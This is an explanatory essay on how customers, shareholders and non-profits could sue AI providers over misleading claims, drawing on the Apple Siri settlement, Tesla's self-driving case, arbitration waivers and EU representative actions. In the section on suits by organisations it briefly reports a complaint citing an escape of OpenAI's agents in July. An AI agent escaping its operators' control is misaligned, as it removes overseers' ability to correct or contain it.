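Gibson Dunn's *Class Actions 2025 Fourth Quarter Update* (2026), a review by a law firm that defends companies in class actions, describes a Missouri suit over Folgers coffee. A federal appeals court undid that class because the outcome depended on what individual shoppers had seen, understood and relied on. But in April 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld a consumer class against the drug maker Bayer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Drake v. Bayer Healthcare LLC*. The Chamber, a business lobby, had argued that many members of that class might not have suffered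 any harm.

### Proving that customers saw the same claim

No court ruled that Apple's buyers could have gone to trial as a class, so the two cases don't establish that customers can sue together over a big advertising campaign but not over a web page. Apple's settlement avoided the question of what each buyer saw. Claimants only have to state on the form that they expected one of the new Siri features when they bought the phone and didn't get it.

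Apple also settled before the Tesla ruling, which would have strengthened Apple's bargaining position because its case was in a federal court under the same Ninth Circuit. Apple's buyers had less to prove, since Apple itself had announced that the features were late, while Tesla's buyers must show that a car's hardware lacks a capability. Any of these differences may have affected the amount Apple paid.

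The Tesla ruling makes it harder for customers to contest AI safety claims, because providers publish many of these claims in long technical documents that few customers open. A lawyer for the 200 deployers would have trouble proving that all of them had read an accuracy figure on page 40 of a system card. The case would be easier if the provider had sent every customer the same data sheet or written the figure into the contract.

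Where accuracy varies from customer to customer, as with the sepsis model, a court could also treat each customer's loss as an individual question. Apple's buyers avoided a similar problem by claiming that everyone had overpaid by the same percentage, however much they would have used the new Siri. That approach works well for a phone with a list price but would be harder for hospitals, which may each have negotiated a different price.

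### Contracts that rule out a class action

Many customers can't bring a class action because their contracts require arbitration, a private proceeding before an arbitrator instead of a judge. Arbitration clauses often include a class waiver, a promise to bring claims only individually. Particle.news' *Tesla Faces Class-Action Backlash Over Long‑Promised Self‑Driving* reports that arbitration agreements had already limited LoSavio's group to roughly 3,000 owners before the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

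The leading case on class waivers between businesses is *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2013. Italian Colors, a California restaurant, and other merchants accused American Express of using the popularity of its charge cards to make them accept its credit cards too, at fees about 30% higher than those of competing cards. To prove this, they needed an economist's analysis that would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars and possibly more than $1 million. Each merchant could recover at most $12,850, or $38,549 after the tripling that competition law allows.

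The analysis would have cost $1 million, as much as 26 merchants could recover at most. The merchants could not share that cost through a class action, because each had signed a contract that required arbitration and ruled out class proceedings. They argued that enforcing the waiver would in practice take away their rights under competition law. The court ruled against them five to three. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a right still exists even if proving a violation isn't worth the expense.

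Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, summed up the majority's answer to the merchants as "Too darn bad." She pointed out that the contract also blocked other ways to share or recover the cost. Its confidentiality clause kept merchants from commissioning a common report, and American Express wouldn't have had to reimburse them if it lost. She thought the merchants could have arbitrated individually if the contract had left them some way to make it affordable.

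The 200 deployers would be in much the same position, since the test would cost $400,000 and each of them would gain $10,000. Whether their contracts contain a waiver depends on the provider. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, for example, required individual arbitration and barred class proceedings, while Google Cloud's standard agreement has long required disputes to go to courts in Santa Clara County, California. Providers revise these terms often and negotiate them with large customers, so a deployer would need to check the version it signed.

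Customers and workers have sometimes put pressure on companies that require arbitration by filing thousands of individual cases at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 of its couriers, which meant paying about $9.5 million in fees before any hearing. This tactic works because the rules for consumers and workers put most of the fees on the company. A business that files a case usually pays its own filing fee, so 200 deployers wouldn't have the same leverage.

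A deployer that can go to court faces other obstacles that an iPhone buyer doesn't:

- Some consumer laws exclude it. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, one of the laws behind the Apple case, protects only people who buy for personal, family or household use.
- Business contracts commonly supply software "as is" and warn that a model's output may be wrong.
- They often state that the written contract is the whole agreement, which makes it harder to rely on a figure from an advertisement. Claims of deliberate fraud can sometimes survive such a clause.
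- They usually cap the provider's liability, often at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. A deployer that paid $6,000 and lost $10,000 would recover $6,000 at most.

Businesses do better when they buy an ordinary consumer product. Brian Danitz, a lead lawyer in the Apple case, said the settlement would help "consumers and companies nationwide", according to Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *$250 Million Settlement Proposed in Apple AI False Advertising Case* (2026). People who never signed the provider's terms also do better. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. They sued as copyright owners rather than customers, so no customer contract barred their class action.

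### Shareholders

Shareholders can sue as a group over a false public statement more easily than customers can. Since *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, American courts have generally presumed that investors relied on a company's important public statements, even if they never read them, because the share price reflects what investors believe. Investors in a listed AI company could therefore contest a false safety claim without proof that they had seen it, which Tesla's buyers lacked. Apple still faces a separate class action by shareholders over the Siri delay because its settlement with customers does not cover their claims.

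Shareholder lawsuits may become more important as AI companies sell shares to the public, as Anthropic has applied to do. Like other lawsuits, they are suited to challenging claims about process, but shareholders lose money only if the share price falls when the truth comes out. Evidence that a provider had made up its safety tests might cause such a fall, but evidence that its model misreads a few invoices in a hundred probably wouldn't. Deployers could learn from a shareholder case for free but would get no money from it.

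### Suits by organisations

An organisation can also sue over practices that affect many people, even if it doesn't represent a class. In November 2026 four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* says they accuse the companies of knowingly building technology that could be catastrophic for humanity.

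Platkin, Harrow and colleagues' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) makes little effort to show that the companies have exaggerated how safe their products are. It quotes the companies' own warnings about AI and agrees with them, then argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm, citing incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. The suit therefore mainly challenges how the companies behave, although it could bring out internal records that bear on their safety claims.

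The non-profits want a court order, not damages, so there is no fund from which their lawyers could take a percentage. The organisations and their lawyers have to cover the costs themselves, presumably with help from donors. If the non-profits win and the case has enforced an important right for the public's benefit, California law lets a judge make the companies pay the non-profits' lawyers.

The non-profits must also show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, California has let private parties sue under its Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023, the state's supreme court held that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter the practice it objects to. A group that has paid staff to respond to unsafe AI products might therefore qualify. A trade association of deployers could try to sue on the same basis to get a false accuracy claim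 withdrawn, but its members would receive no compensation for past losses.

In the European Union, a 2020 directive requires every member state to let approved bodies, mostly consumer organisations, sue on behalf of consumers. In these representative actions, they can seek an order to stop a practice or compensation for the consumers it harmed. The directive covers many EU laws, which now include the AI Act. An organisation that wants a practice stopped doesn't have to prove that any particular consumer lost money. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence.

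The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. Someone who relies on a chatbot for advice on their own taxes is covered, but a hospital, a bank or a maker of recruitment software isn't. Some countries also let businesses take part in collective claims. Germany includes those with fewer than ten employees and a turnover of no more than €2 million, and the Netherlands includes businesses of any size.

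European suits are also harder to finance. The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, so a consumer organisation that sues risks having to pay the provider's costs as well as its own. Outside investors may fund a case in return for a share of the proceeds, but Germany limits that share to 10%. On a €2 million claim, an investor could earn at most €200,000, too little to justify risking €400,000 on a test. In some countries, consumers must also sign up to receive compensation, so those who never get round to it receive nothing.

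European businesses can also transfer their claims to a company that sues for all of them and keeps part of what it wins. Thousands of haulage firms did this after the EU fined Europe's truck makers for fixing prices. The deployers could do the same if their contracts allowed it, but each would have to sign up.

### Small payments and large fees

Many customers dislike how class actions end. In *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, the software developer Michael Tsai (2026) wrote that $25 "doesn't seem like much consolation" to someone who bought an $800 phone for features that never arrived. He quotes another developer, Manton Reece, who thinks such lawsuits are mostly about "the lawyers skimming some of the money".

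Payments of $61 would answer part of the first complaint, since the experts think the average buyer overpaid by that amount. They would not help the nine in ten buyers who may never file a claim. Apple has most buyers' contact details, so a court could in principle order automatic payments, but dividing the money left after fees and costs among all 37 million phones would yield less than $5 per phone.

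The fee is harder to defend. By May 2026 the lawyers had worked about 12,700 hours on the case, worth $11.9 million at their usual rates. A fee of $70 million would be nearly six times that, or about $5,500 an hour. Lawyers reply that they earn nothing from the cases they lose. But at that multiple, a firm would break even if it won about one case in six, and the Apple case probably had better odds than that. The judge can award less than the lawyers request. In *Stewart et al v. Apple, Inc* (2022), for instance, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cut a requested 33% to 25%.

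A percentage fee also encourages lawyers to settle too early. Suppose another $100,000 of work would raise a settlement by $300,000. The customers would gain, but a lawyer on a 25% fee would earn only $75,000 more and so lose $25,000. This is one reason a judge has to approve the deal, although the judge hears mostly from two sides that both want it approved.

Defenders of class actions argue that deterrence matters more than compensation. A company that expects to pay for a false claim has a reason not to make it, whether the money goes to customers, lawyers or a charity. Apple will pay the full $250 million even if few people file. But if the experts were right that buyers overpaid by $2.26 billion, a company that could settle for 11% of the overpayment each time would still profit from exaggerating. Bad publicity and its own legal bills would reduce that profit, but probably not by enough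 to deter it. Apple disputes that anyone overpaid, so in its view the settlement is more than a fair penalty.

The other main defence of class actions is that they lead to disclosure, which may be the most valuable thing a lawsuit offers when the claims are about process. The Apple case produced more than 38,000 pages. But the lawyers negotiated an order to keep confidential documents private, and the parties settled before a trial could make them public. Other customers therefore learned little about what Apple knew when it advertised the features. No court will rule on whether the advertisements were misleading unless the settlement collapses or another case, such as the shareholders', gets that far.

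Class actions also tend to start from evidence that someone else has produced. Landsheft's lawyers could begin with Apple's own announcement of the delay, and the advertising body's finding soon strengthened their case. A law firm that suspects that an untested accuracy claim is false has no such evidence, and would have to risk the $400,000 to find out whether it had a case.
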